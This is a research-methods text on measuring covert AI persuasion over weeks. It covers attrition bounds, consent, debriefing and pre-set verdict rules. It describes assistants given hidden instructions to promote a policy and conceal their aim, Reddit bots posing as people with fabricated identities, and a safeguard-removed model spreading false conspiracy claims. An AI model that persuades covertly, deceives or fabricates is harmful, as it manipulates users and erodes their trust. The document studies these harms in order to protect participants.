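Dropout can bias the estimated effect even when participants were randomly assigned. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people per arm, and the assistant has a true effect of two points after 12 weeks. If everyone answered, support would average 52 in the treatment arm and 50 in the control arm. But a quarter of each arm drops out. In the control arm, the people who leave are no different from the rest, so the average stays at 50. In the treatment arm, they are mostly people whom the assistant irritated, and their support averages 44. The 750 who remain in that arm average 54.7, so the estimated effect is 4.7 points, more than twice the true effect.

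This is differential attrition, even though the dropout rates are identical. Comparing the rates is a useful first check, but it detects only differences in how many people drop out. In the 2026 re-survey, return rates did not differ between the AI and human conditions, which makes AI's lead over people more credible. The same check matters for the control arm, since the 1.9 points are measured against it.

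Researchers can also compare the starting answers of people who left and people who stayed. The moral-values study did this and found no significant differences in initial ratings, age or gender, but with only six people missing, it could have detected only very large differences. Researchers also can't tell from starting answers whether the persuasion itself made someone leave.

#### Reweighting

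Reweighting makes the people who return stand in for similar people who don't. Each person who returns gets a weight:

weight = 1 / probability of returning

Suppose half of each arm initially opposed the policy and half supported it. 60% of the opponents and 90% of the supporters return. The persuasion has left opponents four points more favourable and supporters one point.

| | Started with | Returned | Effect | Weight |
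|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 500 | 300 | 4 points | 1.67 |
| Supporters | 500 | 450 | 1 point | 1.11 |

Without weights, the average effect is (300 × 4 + 450 × 1) / 750 = 2.2 points. With weights, each group counts as 500 people again and the average is 2.5 points, which is what the researchers would have found with no dropout.

Weighting works only if the people who return resemble the missing people who share their recorded traits. A multi-week trial helps because researchers know how much everyone used the assistant and how they answered the survey at the end of the six weeks. They can use these records to estimate each person's probability of returning, separately in each arm. But weights based on these records can't correct for someone dropping out because of an argument with the assistant the day after the survey.

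#### Best and worst cases

Bounds show how far the missing people could change the result. Another invented trial has 1,000 people per arm. In the treatment arm, 800 return and average 54, while in the control arm, 750 return and average 50.

| Assumption about the missing people | Effect |
|---|---|
| They resemble those who returned in the same arm | 4.0 points |
| The persuasion left no effect on them | 3.2 points |
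| Assignment affected who returned in one direction only | 1.1 to 7.3 points |
| They could have given any answer at all | −19.3 to 25.7 points |

The last row shows the true best and worst cases. In the worst case, all 200 people missing from the treatment arm would have answered 0 and all 250 missing from the control arm would have answered 100. The treatment average would then be 43.2 and the control average 62.5. These bounds need no assumptions, but they are nearly always too wide to be useful. On a 0 to 100 scale, their width is 100 times the sum of the two dropout rates, which is 45 points here.

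The third row uses Lee bounds, which are narrower because they assume that being in the treatment arm made some people more likely to return and nobody less likely. Under that assumption, 50 of the people who returned in the treatment arm would have dropped out if they had been in the control arm. Nobody knows which 50, so researchers remove the 50 highest answers to get the lower bound and the 50 lowest to get the upper bound. If the 50 highest answers average 98, the other 750 average (800 × 54 − 50 × 98) / 750 = 51.1, which is 1.1 points above the control arm. If the 50 lowest answers average 5, the other 750 average 57.3.

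Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds on their immediate results. In two of the 2026 studies, people were more likely to drop out of the arms with human persuaders than out of the AI and control arms, but AI's lead stayed above zero at both bounds. However, the method doesn't correct for differences in who drops out when return rates are equal. It then removes nobody, and the bounds shrink to a single number even if irritated people left one arm and busy people left the other.

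For the middle course in the second row, Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% of participants who did not complete the follow-up had gone back to their original beliefs. This reduced the effect from 16.8 to 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9). The test is demanding, but it is not the worst case because some of the missing participants could have ended up believing the conspiracy theory more firmly than before.

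All these methods work better when fewer people are missing. Researchers can hold back most of the fee until participants complete the last survey, and they should send the same reminders to every arm. They can also pick a random fifth of the people who don't respond, offer them much more money, and count each one who answers as five people in the analysis. If nearly all of that fifth respond, researchers can estimate what the missing people think without assuming anything about why they left.

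### Outside events and repeated surveys

News that moves both arms equally doesn't change the difference between them, but news that gives the control arm the same arguments the assistant gave the treatment arm can shrink it. For example, support might be 56 in the treatment arm and 50 in the control arm when use ends. If a newspaper campaign for the policy then repeats arguments the treated participants have already heard, support might rise to 54 in the control arm and stay at 56 in the treatment arm. The effect would fall from six points to two, although nobody the assistant persuaded had changed back. Researchers should therefore report both arms' averages at every survey, as well as the difference.

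Follow-up in an election trial has to account for polling day, because researchers can no longer ask people how they intend to vote after it. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and analysed how far the effects persisted. A shift in voting intention has to last only until people vote, so a trial of campaign chatbots needs a survey just before the election more than one at a round number of weeks.

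If everyone takes the follow-up in the same week, researchers can't separate the effect of time from the effect of that week's news. In the 2026 re-survey, everyone answered in September, so people who had talked to an AI in different studies had waited different lengths of time but answered amid the same news. Enrolling participants over several months spreads out the follow-ups, so a single event affects only some of them.

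People also feel pressure to keep their answers consistent from one follow-up to the next. If this pressure is stronger among people who were persuaded, a survey in week 10 makes the persuasion last longer than it otherwise would. Researchers could measure this by letting a random half of each arm skip that survey, but a trial the size of the example trial could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more between the effects in the two halves. Keeping the number of surveys small is more practical. Debriefing can also change later answers, so researchers have to record whether it came before or after each survey.

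### The schedule of the example trial

The example trial (invented, with illustrative numbers) has four surveys:

| Survey | Week of the trial | Weeks since use ended | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | Assignment and adjustment |
| End of use | 6 | 0 | Size of the effect while it is fresh |
| First follow-up | 10 | 4 | Shape of the decline |
| Second follow-up | 18 | 12 | Primary measure |

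Four weeks would be too soon to test the claim, since an effect on policy attitudes may still be falling quickly then. A survey after a year would give better evidence about lasting harm, but far fewer people would answer it.

The researchers invite everyone to every survey, including people who stopped using the assistant in the first week, so that they still compare the arms as assigned. Answers count if they arrive within 14 days of the invitation. The main analysis uses everyone who answers the 12-week survey, and the researchers also report results with reweighting and with Lee bounds.

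Past evidence suggests that a lasting shift of 2.5 points would be hard to achieve. If 17% of an effect remains after 12 weeks, as on the curve with a lasting part, the assistant would have to move people by about 15 points initially. AI averaged less than that in the 2026 conversations, even though it was openly arguing. Weeks of repeated contact might have a longer-lasting effect than one conversation, though Hackenburg and colleagues call this an open question. The researchers should still expect a small effect at 12 weeks.

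Researchers should also avoid comparing retention ratios between the hidden-goal arm and the overt arms. Both overt arms have a conversation in week six, just before the end-of-use survey. The hidden-goal assistant may have last mentioned the policy in week three, so much of its influence could have faded before the survey. If both effects fade along the same curve, one that is already three weeks old at the survey would appear to retain 33% over the next 12 weeks, against 17% for a fresh one. The covert persuasion would then look twice as durable when it wasn't. Comparing the effects in points at week 18 avoids this problem.

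## Consent, debriefing and correction of false beliefs

Debriefing means telling participants after a study what it was about and correcting any false beliefs they formed during it. In a long trial of covert persuasion, being honest with participants makes its effects harder to measure. Telling them beforehand that an assistant will try to influence them weakens the influence. If they are told as soon as they stop using it, a survey 12 weeks later can only measure the effects that remain after the correction. But if the researchers wait until after that survey, some participants spend three months holding a view that the assistant was secretly instructed to promote.

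Researchers can't take back a disclosure, so a trial that compares the same people before and after one has to use a fixed order. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. Everyone had two conversations before learning about this and two afterwards. Because the order was fixed, practice or tiredness could also explain a difference between the first two conversations and the last two.

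### What a warning does to the effect

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* shows how much disclosure matters. In its July 2026 experiment, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The researchers kept the chatbot the same for everyone and randomised only what people learned about it.

| What participants saw | Rise in support (points out of 100) |
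|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying "AI-generated" | 13.1 |
| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The instructions named the side the chatbot would take and its method, and told it to conceal its aim. Compared with the label alone, the instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The label alone made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. At least 98% of people in every arm knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned little from the label. A trial therefore loses almost nothing by telling participants they are talking to an AI. EU law has required providers to tell chatbot users this since 2 August 2026.

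Part of each rise may be ordinary drift, which cancels out in the comparisons between arms. A demand effect is harder to exclude, because people who have just read that a chatbot was instructed to persuade them may understate how much their beliefs changed to avoid looking gullible.

Even a general warning can greatly reduce how much an AI changes people's attitudes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning reduced attitude change by 48% (37% to 60%). In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, but both estimates are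 imprecise, so one warning could still be clearly better than the other.

The true reduction in persuasion may be larger than 48%, because the AI mostly argued against people's starting views, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle even without persuasion. If two points of an eight-point change came from this drift, a warning that removed four points would have removed four of the six points due to persuasion, which is two thirds rather than half.

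### What consent wording does to the estimate

A consent form that mentions persuasion also warns participants about it. All participants read the same form, so the comparison between arms stays fair, but the result applies to people who have been warned.

Suppose a hidden instruction would move unwarned users by 2.5 points after 12 weeks, but the warning in the consent form halves that effect. The example trial, with 1,072 completers per arm, would then have only about a 37% chance of detecting the remaining 1.25 points. It would need almost 4,300 completers per arm to restore 90% power.

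Researchers shouldn't simply double their estimate to compensate, because in both sets of experiments people read the warning just before one conversation. People who read a form weeks earlier might have forgotten it, or it might have made them suspicious of the assistant from the first day. If an ethics committee accepted two wordings, randomly assigning them would measure the difference, but a trial of this size could reliably detect only a large difference.

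Some studies have disclosed more than others. In their 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that information in the study might be inaccurate and didn't hide that their partner was an AI. Participants in *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) believed the researchers were studying "utility and design preference", but the main question was whether participants would respect copyright. Akbulut and colleagues told people in their finance and health studies that they were testing a new AI platform.

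Telling participants a false purpose probably conceals the hypothesis better than giving them a vague one, but it means they consent to a different study from the one being run. For a trial lasting weeks, asking participants to consent to not knowing the full purpose is more honest. Researchers can state on the consent form that the assistant may argue for positions, that they are withholding part of the purpose, and when they will explain it.

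### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView between November 2024 and March 2025 without users' consent. Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, an AI judge chose one, and an account posing as a person posted it. In one condition, another model first guessed the original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments.

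One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and another to be a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators later released and found that 43% adopted an identity and 65% claimed personal experience.

Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that a faculty ethics committee received an application for four studies in April 2024. Only this one involved AI bots, according to Swissinfo. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't legally binding. The researchers told nobody in the forum about the study and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. They also switched from the value-based arguments the committee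 had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again, according to the moderators' post, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025).

The moderators learned of the experiment only in March 2025, when it was over, and told their members in April. They said they would have refused permission, and that even a well-designed study done this way would be unethical. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were debating people. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia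 Hurst said that participants provide a service and must be told the risks even when they are low.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that they had checked every comment for harm. They also argue, in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, that malicious actors could already use the same methods on a far larger scale. That risk is a good reason to study covert persuasion, but it doesn't justify experimenting on people who never volunteered. Kalla later tested eight weeks of covert persuasion with a custom-built chatbot instead of entering someone else's community.

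The university formally warned the principal investigator, though it initially said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

The secrecy also limited what the experiment could measure. A delta doesn't show how much someone's view changed or whether the change lasted. The researchers also had no practical way to debrief everyone who had read the comments, most of whom may never have replied to one.

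### Whether a correction works

The best evidence on correcting AI persuasion comes from four experiments by Costello and colleagues, with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for or against it. Participants whose AI had argued for the theory then had a two-stage debriefing. First, they read that the AI might have used fabricated information and confirmed that they understood this. Then they talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim.

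| Belief in the conspiracy (points out of 100) | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rise after the AI argued for it | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| Fall after the correction | 19.2 | 15.4 |
| Final belief compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the correction more than reversed the persuasion. But participants gave their last rating right after learning that the AI had probably misled them, when the answer the researchers hoped for was obvious. The ratings also don't show whether the correction lasted. The 2024 finding that the effect of AI debunking lasted two months is encouraging, although those participants had not first heard an AI argue for the theory.

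The correction may also have failed to reverse two side effects. When the AI argued for one conspiracy theory, participants came to believe more in others it had never mentioned, and they trusted AI more. The researchers measured both effects before the correction but not after it, so either could have persisted.

If debriefing leaves participants believing a claim less than they did before the trial, that is welcome when the claim is almost certainly false. But a correction that turned people against a tax, for example, would be persuasion in the other direction. On policy questions, researchers should correct false claims and supply the arguments the AI left out. They can then check whether the treatment arm's average has moved back to the control arm's.

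To make sure that participants understood the debriefing, Akbulut and colleagues required them to watch a video, read a text and complete a comprehension quiz. But participants gave their final ratings before the debriefing, so the study can't show whether it reversed any changes in their views.

Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief survives after the evidence for it has been discredited. Choices can persist in a similar way. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants could keep the book they had chosen or take cash instead, and they decided again after learning which books were sponsored. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in one condition (−0.6 to 3.1) and 3.2 in another (1.4 to 5.1). This shows that disclosure after a choice may change very little, even when the choice is easy to reverse. It doesn't prove that a false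 belief survived, because some participants had presumably found a book they wanted to read.

### When to debrief

| Timing | What researchers can measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the last conversation | The immediate effect, and how well the correction works | No measure of how long uncorrected persuasion lasts |
| After the last follow-up | Persistence without correction | People stay misled for longer, and some become unreachable |
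| In stages | How people react to each piece of information | Early stages can give away the rest |
| At a random time | Persistence with and without correction | Fewer people in each comparison |

Immediate debriefing is the obvious choice for a trial with no follow-up, because delayed debriefing needs a reliable way to reach people again. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) debriefed participants late, through a follow-up task that paid $0.50 and linked to a balanced overview of the issue. In total, 1,469 people completed it, half of them in 109 seconds or less. That may be enough time to explain a brief writing task, but it seems short for explaining six weeks of hidden influence.

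A staged debriefing reveals one thing at a time. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the researchers revealed the assistant's hidden incentive, asked people to judge its advice again, and then explained the whole study. A long trial that corrects false claims at week six may not be able to keep the hidden goal secret until week 18, because corrections that all concern one policy would make the goal fairly easy to guess.

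With random timing, half of each arm gets the debriefing at the end of use and the other half after the last survey. If the treatment and control arms differ after 12 weeks by three points among people who haven't been debriefed and by half a point among those who have, the debriefing removed an estimated 2.5 points. This design also spares half the participants the delay. In the example trial, however, it would leave only 536 completers per arm for measuring persistence without correction. The smallest effect the trial could detect with 90% power would rise from 2.5 to 3.5 points, and the smallest detectable effect of the debriefing would be five points.

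### Limits on topics and false claims

Delaying the debriefing prolongs any harm from a false belief, so the topic must be one on which a mistaken view can do little damage for several months. *Sensed but Not Told* used everyday opinions and avoided personal health, financial and safety decisions. A long trial should also avoid any policy due for a public vote before the debriefing, because participants can't change their votes afterwards. Measuring outcomes shouldn't cause harm either. Costello and colleagues asked people to write mock social media posts to avoid prompting anyone to publish a real one promoting a conspiracy.

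Researchers can also forbid the AI to make false claims. In the third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its average effect when arguing for a conspiracy fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because it refused to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations. The effect would probably fall less on a policy question, where both sides have good arguments.

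The instruction reduced the share of false claims from 23% to 6%. At about 12 checkable claims per conversation, that leaves roughly seven false claims in every ten conversations. An AI can also mislead with true statements by leaving out their context. Researchers therefore need to check the transcripts before debriefing and give participants the missing context as well as corrections. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a simple format for the corrections, a page listing every claim the participant had rated and whether it was true.

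### Distress and stopping rules

Over six weeks, some people will mention bereavement, debt or thoughts of suicide to an assistant, whatever the trial is about. Software can flag such messages in every arm, and a trained person who doesn't know the participant's arm can read them the same day. If someone seems at risk, the assistant stops all persuasion and gives them details of support services, and a staff member contacts them. The participant stays in their original arm for the analysis, because removing distressed people could hide a harm that the persuasion caused.

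A stopping rule for the whole trial has to distinguish such a harm from misfortune unrelated to the trial. Suppose reviewers confirm serious distress in 29 of 1,430 people with the ordinary assistant and 57 of 1,430 with the hidden-goal assistant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in only about one in 500 trials.

Checking every week makes false alarms more common. Six checks of the accumulating data, each with a 5% threshold, would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to roughly 15%. Dividing the threshold by six, to about 0.8%, keeps that chance below 5%, and the gap in the example would still trigger a stop. Researchers may reasonably choose a looser threshold, because pausing a harmless trial is usually better than continuing a harmful one. One confirmed case of severe harm that the assistant plausibly caused should be enough to pause the trial, without any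 statistical test.

Someone independent of the research team should make these checks and see the distress figures but not the policy answers. That way, the researchers can't stop the trial when the main result happens to look good.

### Transcript privacy and withdrawal

Costello and colleagues put conversations about conspiracy theories online for anyone to browse. A trial that records six weeks of ordinary use needs much tighter rules, because someone who has discussed their job, illness and divorce can still be identified after their name is removed. The consent form should say who can read the conversations, including the company that supplies the model, and when the researchers will delete them. Participants should be able to delete a conversation themselves. Human coders need to see only the passages about the policy, and the researchers can publish the coded data without the transcripts.

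People who learn that they have been deceived should also be able to withdraw their data, as the participants in *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* could. Withdrawals can bias the result. Suppose the hidden goal moved participants in its arm by three points on average, but 10% of them, who had moved by 12 points on average, feel cheated and withdraw. The average effect among the rest is (3 − 0.1 × 12) / 0.9 = 2 points, which is below the trial's margin of 2.5. Researchers should honour every request, report the number of withdrawals in each arm and use bounds to show how much they could change the result.

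### Consent and debriefing in the example trial

Participants in the example trial (invented, with illustrative numbers) agree to use an assistant that may argue for positions on public issues. On the consent form, the researchers state that they will explain the full purpose about 18 weeks after the start, and that anyone can leave earlier and hear it immediately. The form does not identify the policy or disclose the hidden instruction. Participants in all arms sign the same form. The assistant may use only accurate arguments.

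Participants receive the full debriefing after answering the 12-week survey. Those who haven't answered within 14 days of being invited to the survey receive the debriefing at that point, and anyone who withdraws from the trial receives it immediately. Stopping use of the assistant doesn't count as withdrawing.

At the debriefing, participants learn which arm they were in, what instructions the assistant had and which side it favoured. They then receive corrections to any false claims in their own transcript, along with the best arguments on both sides. The text on the policy is the same in every arm. People write it, because some participants may not want another chatbot to correct the first one.

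One week later, the researchers ask the policy questions again, along with questions about what the assistant was trying to do. They contact a participant again if any of the following is true:

- the person doesn't know which side the assistant favoured;
- they still believe a false claim that the debriefing corrected;
- their support remains at least 20 points further towards the assistant's side than at the start.

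Many people whom the assistant never persuaded will also meet the last criterion. With an SD of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7 between the two surveys, about 15% of participants would move that far by chance. Others may have changed their minds after thinking about accurate arguments. A staff member therefore offers to go through the evidence and answer questions, but doesn't press anyone to return to their old view.

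The researchers compare the arms at this final check to judge whether the debriefing worked overall. If as many people answer as at 12 weeks, the difference between arms will have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. If a persuasive arm is still clearly ahead of the ordinary one, the researchers send everyone in that arm a further correction and ask them again.

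## Verdict rules fixed before the data are seen

Before they see any answers, researchers write a verdict rule stating which results will lead to which conclusion, so that they don't have to argue about what a result means after it is known. Without such a rule, if the 12-week survey showed that the assistant with a hidden goal shifted people's views by two points, the company selling it could call that negligible, while its critics could call it alarming because two points across millions of users might decide a close vote.

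### Why "statistically significant" is not a verdict

A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time when the true effect is zero. Significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. In these two invented trials, answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

| | People per arm | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval | Significant? |
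|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trial | 50,000 | 0.5 points | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes |
| Small trial | 50 | 6.0 points | −3.8 to 15.8 | No |

The large trial reliably detected an effect one fifth the size of the example trial's margin. The small trial's result is compatible with no effect, but also with an effect six times the margin. Someone judging by significance alone would worry about the assistant in the large trial and clear the one in the small trial.

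The full title of *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* ends "but neither changes incentivised behaviour". The experiment recruited 150 people for each arm. If we assume that the share of the prize people gave away had an SD of 30 percentage points, a comparison of two arms would have a margin of error of about seven points. The experiment would then miss a true five-point effect about 70% of the time, so "we detected no change" would be safer wording.

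### Superiority and equivalence

A superiority test checks whether an effect is larger than some value, usually zero but sometimes the margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter for the decision. An equivalence test checks whether the effect is close enough to zero to ignore, between minus the margin and plus the margin. Researchers running an equivalence test start by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, and they need data to reject that assumption. Failing a superiority test therefore doesn't establish equivalence.

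With a 2.5% error rate for each one-sided comparison, the conditions are:

superior to the margin: (estimate − margin) / standard error > 1.96

equivalent to zero: (margin − estimate) / standard error > 1.96 and (estimate + margin) / standard error > 1.96

If the example trial estimates an effect of 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.77, the two equivalence ratios are 1.9 / 0.77 ≈ 2.5 and 3.1 / 0.77 ≈ 4.0, so the result passes.

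Researchers can skip this arithmetic and look at the 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from −0.9 to 2.1. An effect is superior to the margin if the whole interval lies above 2.5, and equivalent to zero if the whole interval lies between −2.5 and 2.5. (Many researchers use a 90% interval for equivalence, which allows each comparison a 5% error rate.)

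How informative an equivalence claim is depends on its bounds. The disclosure experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* ruled out that an "AI-generated" label changed persuasion by more than 3.7 points. That bound alone would be too wide for someone who considers a 2.5-point change serious.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a difference of 0.55 points in one comparison of debunking conversations, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −3.73 to 4.88. The paper concludes that the change being tested "did not detectably weaken" the effect. The qualifier "detectably" is appropriate because the interval extends well past 2.5 points in both directions.

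Costello and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence for "no effect". But its value depends on the effect size researchers assume under the alternative hypothesis. An estimate near zero is strong evidence against a hypothesis that predicts shifts of 20 points, but almost none against one that predicts shifts of one point. Costello and colleagues checked how their Bayes factors changed under different assumptions, but they added the Bayesian models after the fact. A trial that relied on Bayes factors for its verdict would have to fix the assumed effect size beforehand.

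### The three-way rule

For a trial of harm, researchers can turn the interval into one of three verdicts:

- the effect exceeds the margin if the whole 95% interval lies above it;
- the effect falls short of the margin if the whole interval lies below it;
- otherwise, the result is unresolved.

An effect can be real but smaller than the margin, as when its interval runs from 0.3 to 2.2. An interval from −6 to −3 shows that the assistant pushed people away from its side. That effect also falls short of the margin, but it isn't equivalent to zero, so researchers should report a backlash of that size separately.

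The rule also needs to cover an interval that ends exactly on the margin. Researchers can calculate the interval without rounding and treat this case as unresolved.

### Choosing the margin

One way to choose a margin is to work backwards from the harm. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 10,000 votes. Just over 5,000 people would have had to switch sides to reverse the result, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes. The Democratic firm in the CBS News report had held about 35,000 conversations with voters. A campaign with that reach would have to switch about 14% of the people it talked to, but an assistant used by a million of the voters would have to switch only 0.5%. The margin therefore depends on an estimate of reach that the trial can't supply, and researchers who assume enough users can call almost any effect harmful.

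Researchers can use human persuaders as a benchmark and measure them in the same trial. But in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders moved opinions by between 4.7 points (unselected lay people) and 9.7 points (coached debaters), so researchers can get a lenient margin by choosing highly persuasive humans. The benchmark also ignores how many people each persuader reaches. CBS News reports that campaign chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. An AI half as persuasive as a canvasser would have 50 times the total effect if it talked to 100 times as many people.

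Political advertising gives a much lower margin, about one point. According to AEI, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of the advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The objection to this benchmark is that many people see advertisements without choosing to, but a chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it.

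In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) count both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. They used two survey experiments and a real-world simulation exercise to compare the cost-effectiveness of chatbots with that of standard campaigning. Ranking methods by cost-effectiveness can reverse a ranking by effect size. Suppose an advertisement costs $1 per person reached and persuades one in 100, while a chatbot costs $10 per completed conversation and persuades four in 100. The chatbot is four times as persuasive, but it costs $250 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for the advertisement.

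Comparing a new model with an earlier one is convenient for developers because they can rerun the same test, but small increases add up. With a margin of 2.5 points over the previous model, five successive models could each gain two points without exceeding the margin, and the last would be ten points more persuasive than the model that preceded all five. Comparing every new model with the same fixed reference point avoids this.

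The researchers in the example trial (invented, with illustrative numbers) base their margin on possible harm to a population. If answers follow a bell curve centred on the scale's midpoint, with an SD of 25, a 2.5-point shift moves about 4% of people across the midpoint. In a two-option vote, that would turn a 50–50 split into 54–46 if everyone used the assistant and voted in line with their answers. The researchers record both assumptions. They set the margin in points rather than SDs because a margin of 0.1 SD would grow from 2.5 points to three if the SD turned out to be 30.

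### How often the rule gets it right

At 12 weeks, the example trial has 1,072 completers per arm and a standard error of 0.77 points. The 95% interval extends about 1.5 points either side of the estimate, so the whole interval is below the margin if the estimate is below about 1.0, and above the margin if the estimate is above about 4.0. The table shows how often each verdict would occur.

| True effect (points) | Falls short | Unresolved | Exceeds |
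|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 1 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 90% | Under 1% |
| 2.5 | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 3 | Under 1% | 90% | 9% |
| 4 | 0% | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Wrong verdicts are rare. If the true effect equals the margin, the chance of wrongly concluding that it falls short is 2.5%, and this chance shrinks as the true effect grows. Keeping errors this rare leaves many results unresolved.

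The researchers chose the sample size to give 90% power to distinguish a 2.5-point effect from zero. But the chance of a clear verdict depends on how far the true effect is from the margin, so if the true effect is exactly 2.5 points, the verdict will be "unresolved" 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of declaring a four-point effect above the margin, the trial would need almost 3,000 completers per arm.

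### The rule applied to published results

The studies below had no 2.5-point margin, so the verdicts only illustrate how the rule works. The first four rows show effects measured straight after the conversation, and the last two come from the September 2026 re-survey.

| Comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues | Effect (pp) | 95% interval | Verdict with a margin of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI against elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 | Exceeds |
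| AI against coached debaters | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 | Depends on rounding |
| Debaters after coaching against before | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Depends on rounding |
| AI at human speed and length against coached debaters | 0.0 | −1.7 to 1.6 | Falls short |
| AI against control, 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | Unresolved |
| AI against human persuaders, 5 to 10 months later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 | Falls short |

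The lasting effect of AI persuasion is statistically significant, but under the rule it is unresolved whether the effect reaches 2.5 points. It would fall short of a four-point margin and remain unresolved with a one-point margin. AI's lasting advantage over human persuaders is also statistically significant, but it falls short of 2.5 points. The trial therefore leaves open whether AI persuasion has a serious lasting effect, while answering the separate question of whether that effect is much larger than that of human persuasion, which it is not.

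Hackenburg and colleagues write that debaters could "tie" the AI once it was limited to human speed and length. Calling it a tie is fair if differences under two points don't matter, but with a margin of one point, the same data would be inconclusive.

The re-survey can't substitute for the example trial, because it followed up single overt conversations after 5 to 10 months, whereas the trial follows up six weeks of covert influence after 12 weeks.

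Kalla's eight-week trial is closer in design, but it reports effects in SD, so the nearest equivalent to the example trial's margin is 0.1 SD. The overt conversation's effect of 0.36 SD clearly exceeds that. The covert effect of 0.034 SD would be unresolved, because the rough interval calculated earlier, −0.05 to 0.12 SD, crosses the margin. Adjusting for starting views with a correlation of 0.8 would narrow the interval to about −0.02 to 0.09 SD, and the effect would then fall short of the margin. Dropout would widen the interval again. Either way, the verdict would cover influence over eight weeks of use, but not how much of it remained three months later.

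### Several outcomes

Testing several outcomes raises the risk of false positives, just as testing several subgroups does. The simplest protection is to base the verdict on a single primary outcome.

The number of tests matters when interpreting a significant result. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates of how persuasive individual people were, and three appeared to beat the AI at the 5% level. Those three would look exceptionally talented if reported alone, but if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such results.

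Researchers who want verdicts on several outcomes can divide the 5% error rate among them, which is safe but reduces statistical power. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Hackenburg and colleagues used for their 14 subgroup traits, is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, so it allows a few when there are many real effects. Researchers can also sort outcomes into families in advance and label anything else exploratory, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* did with the measure of persuasion knowledge in its disclosure experiment.

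Ordered testing avoids dividing the error rate among outcomes. Researchers fix the order of the outcomes in advance, test each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first one that isn't significant. The chance of any false positive stays at 5% because a later outcome counts only if all the earlier ones passed. But researchers can't claim even a large effect near the bottom of the list if an outcome above it wasn't significant.

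In the example trial, the researchers test the secondary outcomes against zero only if the primary effect exceeds the margin. They test the accuracy of people's beliefs first, then certainty, then petition signing, which is last because so few people sign that a nonsignificant result is likely. If the researchers were more worried about action than opinion, they should make signing the primary outcome and recruit enough people to measure it.

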